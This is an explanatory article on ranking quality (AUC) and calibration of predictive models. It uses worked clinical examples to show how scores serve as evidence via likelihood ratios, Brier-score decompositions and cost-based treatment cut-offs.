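# Ranking quality and calibration in deep models, and the use of model scores as evidence

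## What do ranking quality, calibration and strength of evidence mean?

A predictive model takes a description of a case (a patient, a loan application, a DNA variant) and returns a number that should be higher when some event is more likely. Statisticians judge these numbers in two main ways. *Ranking quality*, or discrimination, is how well the numbers place cases where the event happens above cases where it doesn't. *Calibration* is how closely the numbers, read as probabilities, match how often the event happens. Among cases given 70%, for example, it should happen about 70% of the time. Research on calibration is much older than machine learning, as Lane notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), but interest surged after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern networks were more accurate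 than earlier ones but worse calibrated.

The distinction matters when someone uses a model's output as one piece of evidence among several. For example, a clinical geneticist may have to decide how much weight to give a deep-learning score for a variant, a family history and a laboratory result.

### Scores and ranking

A hypothetical screening model for a disease has scored 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. It has only three possible outputs, which keeps the arithmetic short.

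| Model's output | People | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 20% | 160 | 32 | 128 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The model gives each person a number, called their *score*. These scores look like probabilities, but ranking quality depends only on their order, so a score could also be a mark out of ten or the raw output of a neural network, which has no upper or lower limit.

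The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC (also AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of ill people above the cut-off against the share of healthy people above it. More simply, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with a tie counting as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this meaning to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

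There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs for the screening model. The ill person scores higher in 49,184 of them, and 34,832 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 49,184 + 17,416 = 66,600, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUC of 0.74.

Hanley and McNeil's own example used ratings rather than probabilities. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases gave 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal case, and the AUC was 0.893. Computing it doesn't require knowing what probability a rating of 4 stands for.

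The AUC can stay the same even when the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a surgeon who relied on the new numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

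### Calibration

A model is calibrated when, for every probability p that it assigns,

P(event | stated probability = p) = p.

The screening model is calibrated by construction. The disease is present in 28 of the 40 people it scores at 70%, 32 of the 160 it scores at 20%, and 40 of the 800 it scores at 5%.

A *reliability diagram* plots the same comparison, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The screening model would give three points. Real models tend to give nearly every case a different probability, so analysts first sort cases into groups, then plot each group's observed frequency against its average prediction. Van Calster and colleagues note that five or ten groups of equal size are typical, and that the plot's appearance depends on the grouping. People with quite different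 predictions can end up in one group. The basic diagram also doesn't show how many cases each point represents, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a handful of people or half the data.

Van Calster and colleagues plotted a calibration curve for the ADNEX model's predictions for 894 women. The curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, which means that malignant tumours were more common than the model predicted across nearly the whole range of probabilities.

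Suppose the screening model gave the same three groups of people outputs of 1%, 10% and 95% instead of 5%, 20% and 70%. The disease frequencies in the groups would not change, so the outputs would be more extreme than the frequencies. This is *overconfidence*. On the diagram, the point at 95% would fall well below the diagonal, and the points at 1% and 10% would lie above it. The AUC would still be 0.74, because the ranking of the people would be the same.

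*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a tutorial from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses "overconfidence" more loosely, for any case where the observed frequency is lower than the prediction. By that definition, a model that overstates everyone's risk is overconfident. For the probability of an event, it seems better to reserve the word for predictions that are too close to 0 or 1, because overstating everyone's risk is a different fault and needs a different correction.

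Calibration is also a property of groups of cases. Lane points out that if a model assigns 0.7 to one case, the outcome is either 0 or 1, so the prediction misses by 0.7 or 0.3 however good the model is. Ten cases at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven turn out positive. Brom and Weigang (2026) audited models that choose among options supplied by software, and conclude in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration gives a user no information about any single answer.

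Suppose that, of the 160 people whom the screening model puts at 20%, 80 have features that go with a 5% risk and 80 have features that go with a 35% risk. The expected number of cases is 4 + 28 = 32, which is 20% of 160, so the model is calibrated even though 20% is the wrong risk for every person in the group. P(event | p) is an average of P(event | features) over all the people who receive p, so it doesn't show how risk varies among them. A model that separated the two halves would be just as well calibrated and would rank better, and it would have a lower loss on a measure such as the Brier score (the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome).

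A stricter standard requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of features. Van Calster and colleagues call this strong calibration and consider it practically unachievable. ICLR Blogposts' tutorial illustrates the difficulty with a rain forecast. To check the probability for a single day, a forecaster would have to replay that day many times and count how often it rained.

### Confidence calibration

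Much of the deep-learning literature measures something else under the same name. An image classifier chooses among many classes and assigns a probability to each. Guo and colleagues took the class with the highest probability, treated that probability as the network's confidence, and asked how often the chosen class was correct:

P(top answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

*Confidence calibration* means, for example, that 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. Lane describes it as the most common form of calibration for models with several classes.

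Guo and colleagues called the condition "perfect calibration", which overstates what it requires. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) places it on the bottom row of its hierarchy for classification and gives a counterexample. A model always assigns 40%, 30% and 30% to three classes, which actually occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. Its top answer is right 40% of the time, which matches its stated confidence, so it is confidence-calibrated. But the other two probabilities are each off by 20 percentage points, and the top answer isn't the most common class.

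Confidence calibration differs from calibration of an event's own probability even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose a screening model's output is converted into an answer with a confidence, so that a disease probability of 80% becomes "ill, 80% confident" and a disease probability of 20% becomes "healthy, 80% confident". Suppose also that the model gives these two answers equally often, and is right 70% of the time when it answers "ill" and 90% of the time when it answers "healthy". Its answers are right 80% of the time overall, so its confidence is calibrated. But the disease is present in 70% of the cases given a probability of 80%, and in 10% of those given a probability of 20%, so the disease probabilities are wrong in both groups. Anyone who wants evidence about the disease needs the disease probability itself to be calibrated, and a good result on confidence calibration doesn't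 establish that.

AUC comes in the same two versions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so it measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its mistakes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same version for language models, on the grounds that their self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its order is informative. If the original screening model answers "ill" whenever the probability exceeds 50%, it gets 916 answers right and 84 wrong, and the AUC over those pairs is 0.68. The same model's AUC for the disease was 0.74 on the same people, so it helps to check which event each published AUC is about before comparing them.

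### From a score to evidence

Before anyone looks at a score, the best available probability that any given person among the 1,000 has the disease is 10%. This is the *base rate*, or prior. In odds, p/(1−p), it is 1 to 9.

How strongly should an output of 70% move that figure? It occurs in 28 of the 100 ill people and in 12 of the 900 healthy ones, or 28% against 1.33%. The output is therefore 21 times more frequent among the ill. That number is its *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule, written in odds, turns it into a new probability:

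posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Here that gives odds of 21 × 1/9 = 2.33, or a probability of 70%. This matches the model's predicted probability because the model is calibrated in this population.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The 5% output has a ratio of 0.47. The 20% output has a ratio of 2.25, so it is evidence for the disease and doubles the patient's starting probability, even though a patient might find "20%" reassuring. The ratio also depends on exactly which result it describes. In a blood-sugar example from *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019), a reading at or above the cut-off has a ratio of 12, while a reading exactly at the cut-off has a ratio of only 2.68.

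Bayes' rule is often more convenient in logarithms. The *log-odds* of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), and Bayes' rule adds the log of the likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds. In natural logarithms, the 70% output moves a person from −2.2 to 0.8, a shift of 3.0. If a second, independent piece of evidence arrives, its shift adds to the first. Log-odds also make it clearer how much evidence a change near the ends of the probability scale requires. Going from 95% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 5.2, compared with about 1.2 for the same four-point increase from 50% to 54%.

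Calibration errors therefore become errors in the strength of evidence, and they can be large. Someone who accepts the overconfident version's 95% has posterior odds of 19 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 9, that implies a likelihood ratio of 171. But the group contains the same 28 ill and 12 healthy people, so the correct ratio is still 21, and the evidence looks about eight times stronger than it is.

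The AUC does not supply the missing number either. A yes/no test that is positive for 58 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones has an AUC of 0.74, the same as the screening model. But a positive test result has a likelihood ratio of 5.8, which raises a person's probability of illness from 10% to 39%, whereas the screening model's top score raises it to 70%. Using a score as evidence requires knowing how far it should move a probability. That depends on how often the score occurs among positives and among negatives, which cannot be determined from a ranking alone.

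## Can a model be good at one and bad at the other?

A model can rank well and be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as a small example shows. Suppose 300 patients fall into three groups of 100, with true disease risks of 10%, 30% and 60%. One model gives every patient the true risk of their group. A second model doubles the log-odds of those risks. A third gives everyone the base rate, 33.3%.

| Model | Outputs for the three groups | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
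|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.75 | 0.180 | 0.536 |
| Doubled log-odds | 1.2%, 15.5%, 69.2% | 0.75 | 0.192 | 0.607 |
| Base rate | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.637 |

The Brier score codes illness as 1 and health as 0. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). Lower is better for both.

The second model ranks patients exactly as well as the first, but it is overconfident. It gives 100 people a 69.2% chance of being ill, but only 60 of them are. The base-rate model gives all 300 people a 33.3% chance, and 100 of them are ill, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them.

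### Why rescaling leaves the AUC unchanged

The example has 100 ill and 200 healthy people, which makes 20,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The first model gives the ill person the higher score in 12,300 pairs and the same score in 5,400. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (12,300 + 2,700)/20,000 = 0.75. The second model ranks people in the same order with the same ties, so its AUC is also 0.75.

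For the general proof, let T be any strictly increasing function, so that a < b always implies T(a) < T(b). Take an ill person with score s and a healthy person with score t.

- If s > t, then T(s) > T(t), and the pair counts 1 before and after the change.
- If s = t, then T(s) = T(t), and the pair counts ½ both times.
- If s < t, then T(s) < T(t), and the pair counts 0 both times.

The AUC is an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, and each pair's contribution depends only on the order of the two scores. A strictly increasing transformation of the probabilities therefore can't change it. One such transformation doubles the log-odds, which turns p into p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Another divides every probability by 100, as in the ADNEX illustration.

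The same holds for the whole ROC curve, because a cut-off at c on the old scale selects the same people as a cut-off at T(c) on the new one. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists this invariance among the curve's basic properties. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) concludes that the curve and the AUC measure a score's "potential" predictive ability. That word seems right, because they describe how well the score could predict once someone has put it on the right scale.

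The function must be *strictly* increasing to guarantee that the AUC stays the same. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that a non-decreasing change to the outputs preserves the AUC "up to tie-handling conventions". Suppose a model gives 20% to both of the first two groups and 60% to the third. It is still calibrated, because 40 of the 200 people at 20% are ill, but with half credit for ties its AUC falls five points to 0.70.

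### Both faults on real data

Forecasters have long known that calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) points out that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, but few people would call that forecast informative.

*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on 30 tabular tasks, using five test folds per task. A model that always predicted the base rate had the best average rank for calibration (2.07) and the worst for AUC (20.53). Its good calibration was almost guaranteed because the folds kept the share of positives nearly constant between training and test data.

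XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, did better on ranking than on calibration. Its average rank was 9.07 for AUC and 16.65 for calibration, and it failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of the 150 folds. Manokhin then applied *recalibration*, which fits a function on labelled cases to turn a model's outputs into better probabilities. The average test statistic fell from 8.70 to 1.26, inside the range expected of a calibrated model, while the AUC fell by only 0.6%. Log loss improved by 12.6% in one of the paper's tables and by 10.8% in another.

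The test mainly checks whether the average prediction matches the overall frequency, as Manokhin acknowledges, so it can miss a model whose high predictions are too high and whose low predictions are too low. Recalibration can also make predictions worse. On CatBoost, a similar tree-based method that was already fairly well calibrated, the same procedure raised log loss by 2.1%.

### Splitting the Brier score

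The Brier score responds to both faults, and a little algebra separates them. Take all the cases to which a model gives the probability P, and let o be the share of them that turn out positive. Their mean squared error is

o(1 − P)² + (1 − o)P² = (P − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term on the right is zero when P = o, and the second doesn't depend on P. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true frequency, whatever it is. A loss with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, or proper loss, and it is *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Log loss is strictly proper too. The AUC is not, because doubling the log-odds of the true probabilities leaves it unchanged, and Prati and Johari (2026) note in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that it need not even be proper.

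Averaging the equation over all the groups gives the Brier score of the whole model. The average of o(1 − o) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of o between groups, where ō is the base rate. Allan Murphy published the resulting three-part split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average of (P − o)². Despite the name, lower is better.
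- Resolution is the average of (o − ō)², which is larger when the model's groups differ more in how often the event happens.
- Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), which depends on the population and not on the model.

Each average weights groups by their size. In the example, uncertainty is 0.222 for all three models. The true-risk model has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.042. Doubling its log-odds raises reliability to 0.012 and doesn't change resolution. The base-rate model has a reliability and a resolution of 0.

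Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers, using the Brier scores of three forecasts: the original, the original after recalibration, and the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score. The three models in the table are these three forecasts for the overconfident model, so its reliability is 0.192 − 0.180 = 0.012 and its resolution is 0.222 − 0.180 = 0.042.

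Siegert's differences always add up to the original Brier score, but Murphy's terms tend not to if analysts sort predictions into bins, as they do for a reliability diagram, because each bin's average replaces the individual predictions.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Nothing in this depends on squared errors. Bröcker proved a similar split for every strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of possible outcomes. Write f(X) for the model's output on a case with features X, and C for the frequency of the event among all cases that receive the same output. The average loss, or risk, is then

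Risk(f) = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)].

Here d(p, q) is the extra expected loss from stating p when the true probability is q, and e(q) is the expected loss that remains when the forecaster states q. The first average is the *calibration error* and the second is the *refinement error*. For the Brier score, d is (p − q)² and e is q(1 − q), so refinement error is Murphy's uncertainty minus resolution. For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and e is the entropy. The overconfident model's log loss of 0.607 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.071 and a refinement error of 0.536.

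Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, found a more practical way to describe the second term:

Refinement error(f) = min over g of Risk(g∘f).

The function g relabels the model's outputs, and g∘f means running the model and then relabelling. Since g depends only on the output, it assigns the same number to every case with output q. Because the loss is proper, the best number is the frequency of the event among those cases. Choosing this number for every q gives the frequencies C, whose average loss is E[e(C)], the refinement error.

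For the overconfident model, the best relabelling g changes 1.2% to 10%, 15.5% to 30% and 69.2% to 60%. This lowers the Brier score to 0.180, the minimum any relabelling can reach. The base-rate model gives everyone 33.3%, so g can only replace that with another single number, which would raise the Brier score.

Calibration error is then Risk(f) minus that minimum, or the loss that perfect relabelling would remove. Only this part of a model's loss can be repaired afterwards without changing the model. Berta and colleagues use this split to show that the two parts can reach their lowest points at different stages of training. The definition also covers scores that were never meant as probabilities, such as a mark out of ten, since g can map any output to a probability.

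The refinement error stays the same if g keeps different outputs different, and stays the same or rises if g merges some of them. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which every "malignant" answer gets one fixed confidence and every "benign" answer gets another, each equal to the fraction of those answers that are correct. The confidences would be calibrated, but they would no longer separate a doubtful "malignant" answer from a clear one.

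Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also report that common calibration methods often reduce refinement in deep networks. They use "refinement" to mean the separation between a network's right and wrong answers, which differs from the quantity in Berta and colleagues' theorem. Their evidence looks mixed. On a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which some classes are rare, two of the seven calibration methods they list gave a lower AUC than ordinary training, and five gave a higher one.

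Refinement error also differs from the AUC. It measures how much information the outputs carry about the event, regardless of whether higher outputs mean higher or lower risk. A model that gives 60%, 30% and 10% to the three groups whose risks are 10%, 30% and 60% has an AUC of 0.25, which is worse than guessing. Its refinement error is still 0.180, the same as the true-risk model's, because g can reverse the order.

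### One loss, two faults

Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise a proper loss, so a lower loss doesn't show which model ranks better or which is better calibrated. Bröcker notes that one forecast's lack of reliability can outweigh another's lack of resolution, and that which forecast scores better may depend on the scoring rule.

Tripling the log-odds in the example gives outputs of 0.1%, 7.3% and 77.1%. The Brier score is 0.210, still better than the base-rate model's 0.222, but the log loss is 0.748, clearly worse than the base-rate model's 0.637. Log loss penalizes near-certain predictions that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does, and 10 of the 100 people given 0.1% are ill.

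*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four institutions' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had the weakest ranking of the four, while Trinity College Dublin's predicted flares too often. The Korean forecast has a slightly better Brier score than Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193. But it comes last on log loss, with an infinite penalty, because it gave probability zero to an outcome that then happened. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable for a scoring rule to treat that mistake as "an unforgivable sin". Whether the mistake is that serious depends on how someone will use the forecast.

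Calibration and ranking are also less independent than the three models suggest. A calibrated model can output scores near 0 or 1 only for groups in which the outcome is nearly certain. If most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, and both ends are well represented, it must also rank well. A model that ranks poorly can be calibrated only if most of its scores are close to the base rate.

### When risk doesn't rise with the score

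Recalibration can change a model's ranking if, over some range of scores, the event becomes less frequent as the score goes up.

Suppose a fourth model predicts 30% for the people whose risk is 10% and 10% for the people whose risk is 30%, but still predicts 60% for the third group. Its AUC is 0.65 and its Brier score is 0.207. The best g swaps the two lower predictions back, which changes the order of the patients and raises the AUC to 0.75.

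Many recalibration methods don't allow a swap. Isotonic regression, for instance, can only fit non-decreasing functions, so the best it can do is pool the two groups at 20%. That gives an AUC of 0.70 and a Brier score of 0.187. Both are better than before, but a swap would improve them further.

This fault is visible in the ROC curve. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that three conditions are equivalent: the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right; the event's frequency never falls as the score rises; and the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. If the curve does get steeper, there is a range of scores in which a higher score is weaker evidence. They cite medical researchers who call it "irrational" to use such a score directly.

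In a small sample, a dent in the ROC curve may be due to chance. Gneiting and Vogel's illustration has twelve observations. The second-lowest score belongs to a single case, which is positive, and both cases at the next score up are negative. Isotonic recalibration pools the second, third and fourth scores at one third, which raises the AUC on those twelve observations from 0.78 to 0.81. Pooling is sensible there because one case is too little evidence for swapping labels. If the dent reflected thousands of cases, pooling would discard real information.

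### Unlike cases with the same score

A calibrated model can still give the same output to cases with different true risks. The screening model in the previous section was calibrated, but it gave 20% to a group in which half the cases had a 5% risk and half had a 35% risk. The loss caused by such mixing is the *grouping loss*. Suppose Q is the true risk given all of a case's features, and C is the mean of Q among cases with the same output. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the average of (C − Q)², which is the variance of the true risks among cases with the same output. In the 20% group, it is 0.15² = 0.0225.

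Refinement error consists of grouping loss and *irreducible loss*, the part that remains even for someone who knows Q. If the features in the three-group example reveal only group membership, the Brier scores divide as follows.

| Model | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Doubled log-odds | 0.012 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
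| Base rate | 0 | 0.042 | 0.180 | 0.222 |

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain that each part of the loss needs a different remedy. Recalibration can remove only the calibration error. Reducing the grouping loss requires a different score that keeps more of the information in the features. Reducing the irreducible loss requires richer features or better data, so it is "irreducible" only relative to the data the model is given. For example, a new blood test that split the 30% group into high and low risks would bring the loss below 0.180.

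A classifier can have good accuracy and still have grouping loss. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) construct a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy but gives the wrong probability for every case. It outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. The true probabilities vary around these two values without crossing 0.5, so each yes/no answer is still the best available.

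Nobody can compute the grouping loss directly, because the true risks are unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They divide cases with about the same score into regions according to their features, then compare how often the event happens in each region. If a calibrated 70% group splits into equal halves with frequencies of 60% and 80%, its grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The true figure may be higher, because this comparison misses variation inside each half. The full method also corrects for sampling noise and for the extra mixing caused by putting slightly different scores in one bin. The team applied it to pretrained image and language networks and found grouping loss, notably when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

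## Which uses need a true probability, and which need only the order?

A calibration error matters for some uses of a score and not for others. A laboratory that can test only 50 samples and picks the 50 with the highest scores will pick the same 50 even if every probability is far too high, as long as the order is unchanged. But a patient who is told "your risk is 30%" relies on the number itself, so a calibration error can mislead them about their risk.

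| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Picking the k highest-scoring cases | The order |
| Applying a cut-off set and checked on labelled cases | The order |
| Applying a cut-off derived from costs | A true probability, at least near the cut-off |
| Telling a person their risk | A true probability |
| Estimating average loss without labels | True probabilities |
| Combining the score with other evidence | A true probability or a likelihood ratio |

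### When the order is enough

Picking the top k depends on the order near the top of the list, which the AUC doesn't measure separately. The screening model and the yes/no test in the first section both had an AUC of 0.74. A clinic that can follow up 40 of the 1,000 people would reach 28 who are ill by taking the screening model's top 40. The yes/no test is positive for 148 people and can't rank them, so 40 picked at random from those would include about 16 who are ill.

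The order is also not enough when some cases matter more than others. Suppose patient A has a 10% risk, patient B has a 30% risk, and catching the disease in A is worth five times as much as in B. A should come first, because 5 × 10% is more than 30%. A model that doubles the log-odds still ranks the two risks correctly, but it gives them as 1.2% and 15.5%, which puts B first because 5 × 1.2% is less than 15.5%.

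One can also choose a cut-off from labelled data by trying each possible cut-off on cases with known outcomes, keeping the one whose mistakes do the least total harm, and checking it on fresh cases. Any strictly increasing change to the scores would move the best cut-off along with them. The people affected still have to say how harmful each kind of mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues warn against the popular shortcut of maximizing the Youden index (the share of ill people flagged plus the share of healthy people not flagged, minus 1), because it gives the two shares equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine.

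### Deriving a cut-off from costs

With true probabilities, the cut-off follows from the costs alone. Let B be the benefit of treating a person who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated, and let H be the harm of treating a person who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected gain of

pB − (1 − p)H.

This is positive when p/(1 − p) > H/B, so the rule is to treat when

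p > H/(H + B).

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of harm (H) to benefit (B). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. This cut-off is often recommended for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, for choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. It means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries gave cut-offs from 5% to 40%, which correspond to benefit-to-harm ratios from 19 to 1.5.

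The rule compares p with a fixed number, so an error in p can change the decision. In the previous section's example, three groups of 100 patients have true risks of 10%, 30% and 60%. If the benefit of treatment is five times the harm, the cut-off is 1/6, or 16.7%, and a doctor who knows the true risks treats the second and third groups. The overconfident model doubles the log-odds and gives the second group a risk of 15.5%, so a doctor who relies on it leaves that group untreated, including 30 people who are ill.

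### Net benefit

*Net benefit* measures how good such decisions are. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, define it for a cut-off t as

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

At the cut-off t, the factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so the formula subtracts H/B of a useful treatment for each unnecessary one. In the example, five unnecessary treatments cancel one useful one. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

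| Whose probabilities the doctor uses | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 90 | 110 | 0.227 |
| Doubled log-odds | 60 | 40 | 0.173 |
| Base rate for everyone | 100 | 200 | 0.200 |

The base-rate model can't rank patients and puts all of them above the cut-off, so using it means treating everyone. A doctor would still do better here with that approach than by following the overconfident model.

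That can't happen with a calibrated model. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* proves that, if predicted risks match the observed frequency at each level of risk, net benefit at any cut-off is at least as high as from treating everyone or no one. This is because a calibrated model leads to the better choice for each group of patients with the same predicted risk, so making the same choice for everyone can't do better.

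A miscalibrated model can still be useful. ADNEX underestimates risk, but at the 10% cut-off it flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones. Its net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.44, slightly more than the 0.43 from giving everyone advanced surgery.

Net benefit is calculated from assumed values of H and B, and doesn't measure whether acting on the predictions helps. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that models can harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies even when they have good discrimination or calibration after deployment. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from people with a poor predicted outcome, those people may do badly because they weren't treated, which makes the prediction look accurate.

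### The argument that calibration is oversold

Guo and colleagues motivated their work on calibration with a medical example, in which a diagnostic network should hand a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. A 2026 ICLR Blogposts tutorial objects that this task, known as *selective classification*, requires confidence that separates the network's right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

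The tutorial's example is an image classifier that is right half the time. One confidence model gives every image 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but all the images tie, so any cut-off keeps either all of them or none. A second model gives 0.9 to half the images and 0.7 to the other half. The classifier's accuracy on those halves is 80% and 20%, so the confidences are much too high, but a cut-off of 0.8 keeps exactly the half that is 80% accurate.

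So the badly calibrated model is the useful one, as long as someone knows where to put the cut-off. The tutorial is open about this condition. Suppose a user wants the accepted answers to be 80% accurate and trusts the stated confidences. The average of 0.9 and 0.7 is 0.8, so the user would accept every image and get an accuracy of 50%. Only labelled cases would reveal the mistake. (The same problem arises when a language model has to decide whether to answer a question.)

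According to the tutorial, calibration makes it possible to estimate average loss without labels. The expected loss for each case is the predicted probability p times the loss if the event happens, plus 1 − p times the loss if it doesn't. The estimate is the average of these expected losses over all cases. For example, if a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.6 to half the images and 0.4 to the rest, the classifier's accuracy will be about 50%.

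The tutorial applies this to a bank that lends to anyone whose predicted risk of default is below some cut-off. With calibrated predictions, the bank can estimate its profit at each cut-off before any borrower has defaulted, and choose a nearly optimal cut-off. If the model overstates the risk, the bank lends too little, and if it understates the risk, the bank lends too much and may lose money. Even with a calibrated model, the bank won't make a profit if the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, though it can predict this accurately.

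Calibrating the model still requires labels, but this can be done during development, when labels may be easier to get than after deployment. The approach also relies on the model staying calibrated once it is deployed.

### The case that miscalibration harms patients

Clinical statisticians tend to emphasize calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibration* that badly calibrated models mislead patients and lead to too much or too little treatment. Their main example compares QRISK2-2011 with a version of the American Framingham equation adapted by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Both are older scores that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from a short list of facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and neither is a deep model.

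*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) tested two risk scores, QRISK2 and the Framingham equation, on the records of two million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while the Framingham equation overstated men's risk by about five percentage points. At the time, doctors considered a risk of 20% or more high enough to intervene. Of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, QRISK2 placed 110 at or above that threshold and Framingham placed 206.

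In Collins and Altman's results, QRISK2's AUC of 0.771 is for men and Framingham's AUC of 0.776 is for women, so they don't show which model ranks better. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give these figures as the two models' AUCs. If the figures were comparable, Framingham would be the model that ranks better but does worse because of its calibration.

| People aged 35 to 74 | QRISK2 AUC | Framingham AUC |
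|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| Women | 0.802 | 0.776 |

QRISK2 ranks better in both sexes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. It's still good evidence that calibration matters, because an AUC gap of 0.02 seems far too small to explain why one score flags nearly twice as many men. Collins and Altman estimate that, at the 20% cut-off, QRISK2's advantage in net benefit was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no extra unnecessary treatment. UK guidelines have since lowered the cut-off to 10%, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*.

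Van Calster and Vickers isolated the effect with simulations. They generated 500,000 patients at a time, calculated the true risks, then distorted them by shifting or stretching the log-odds, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. In some cases it made the model worse than having no model, and this happened in two situations:

- The model understated risk at a cut-off below the base rate, and did worse than treating everyone.
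- The model overstated risk at a cut-off above the base rate, and did worse than treating no one.

The overconfident model in the 300-patient example is in the first situation, because its cut-off is 16.7% and the base rate is 33.3%. Predictions too close to the base rate lost some net benefit but never did worse than both defaults. The damage was smaller for models that ranked well and for cut-offs near the base rate.

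The same pattern appeared in real patients. A model developed on 150 men in Norway predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue. Among 315 patients in Indiana, its AUC was 0.77, but its log-odds were almost twice as spread out as they should have been. The model did worse than one of the two defaults at cut-offs up to 15% and again between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it no longer did worse than either.

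### Moving the cut-off

The two positions do not conflict mathematically. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best decisions possible from a score alone come from recalibrating it and then applying the cost-based cut-off. It also proves that moving the cut-off on the original score works equally well if the true frequency never falls as the score rises.

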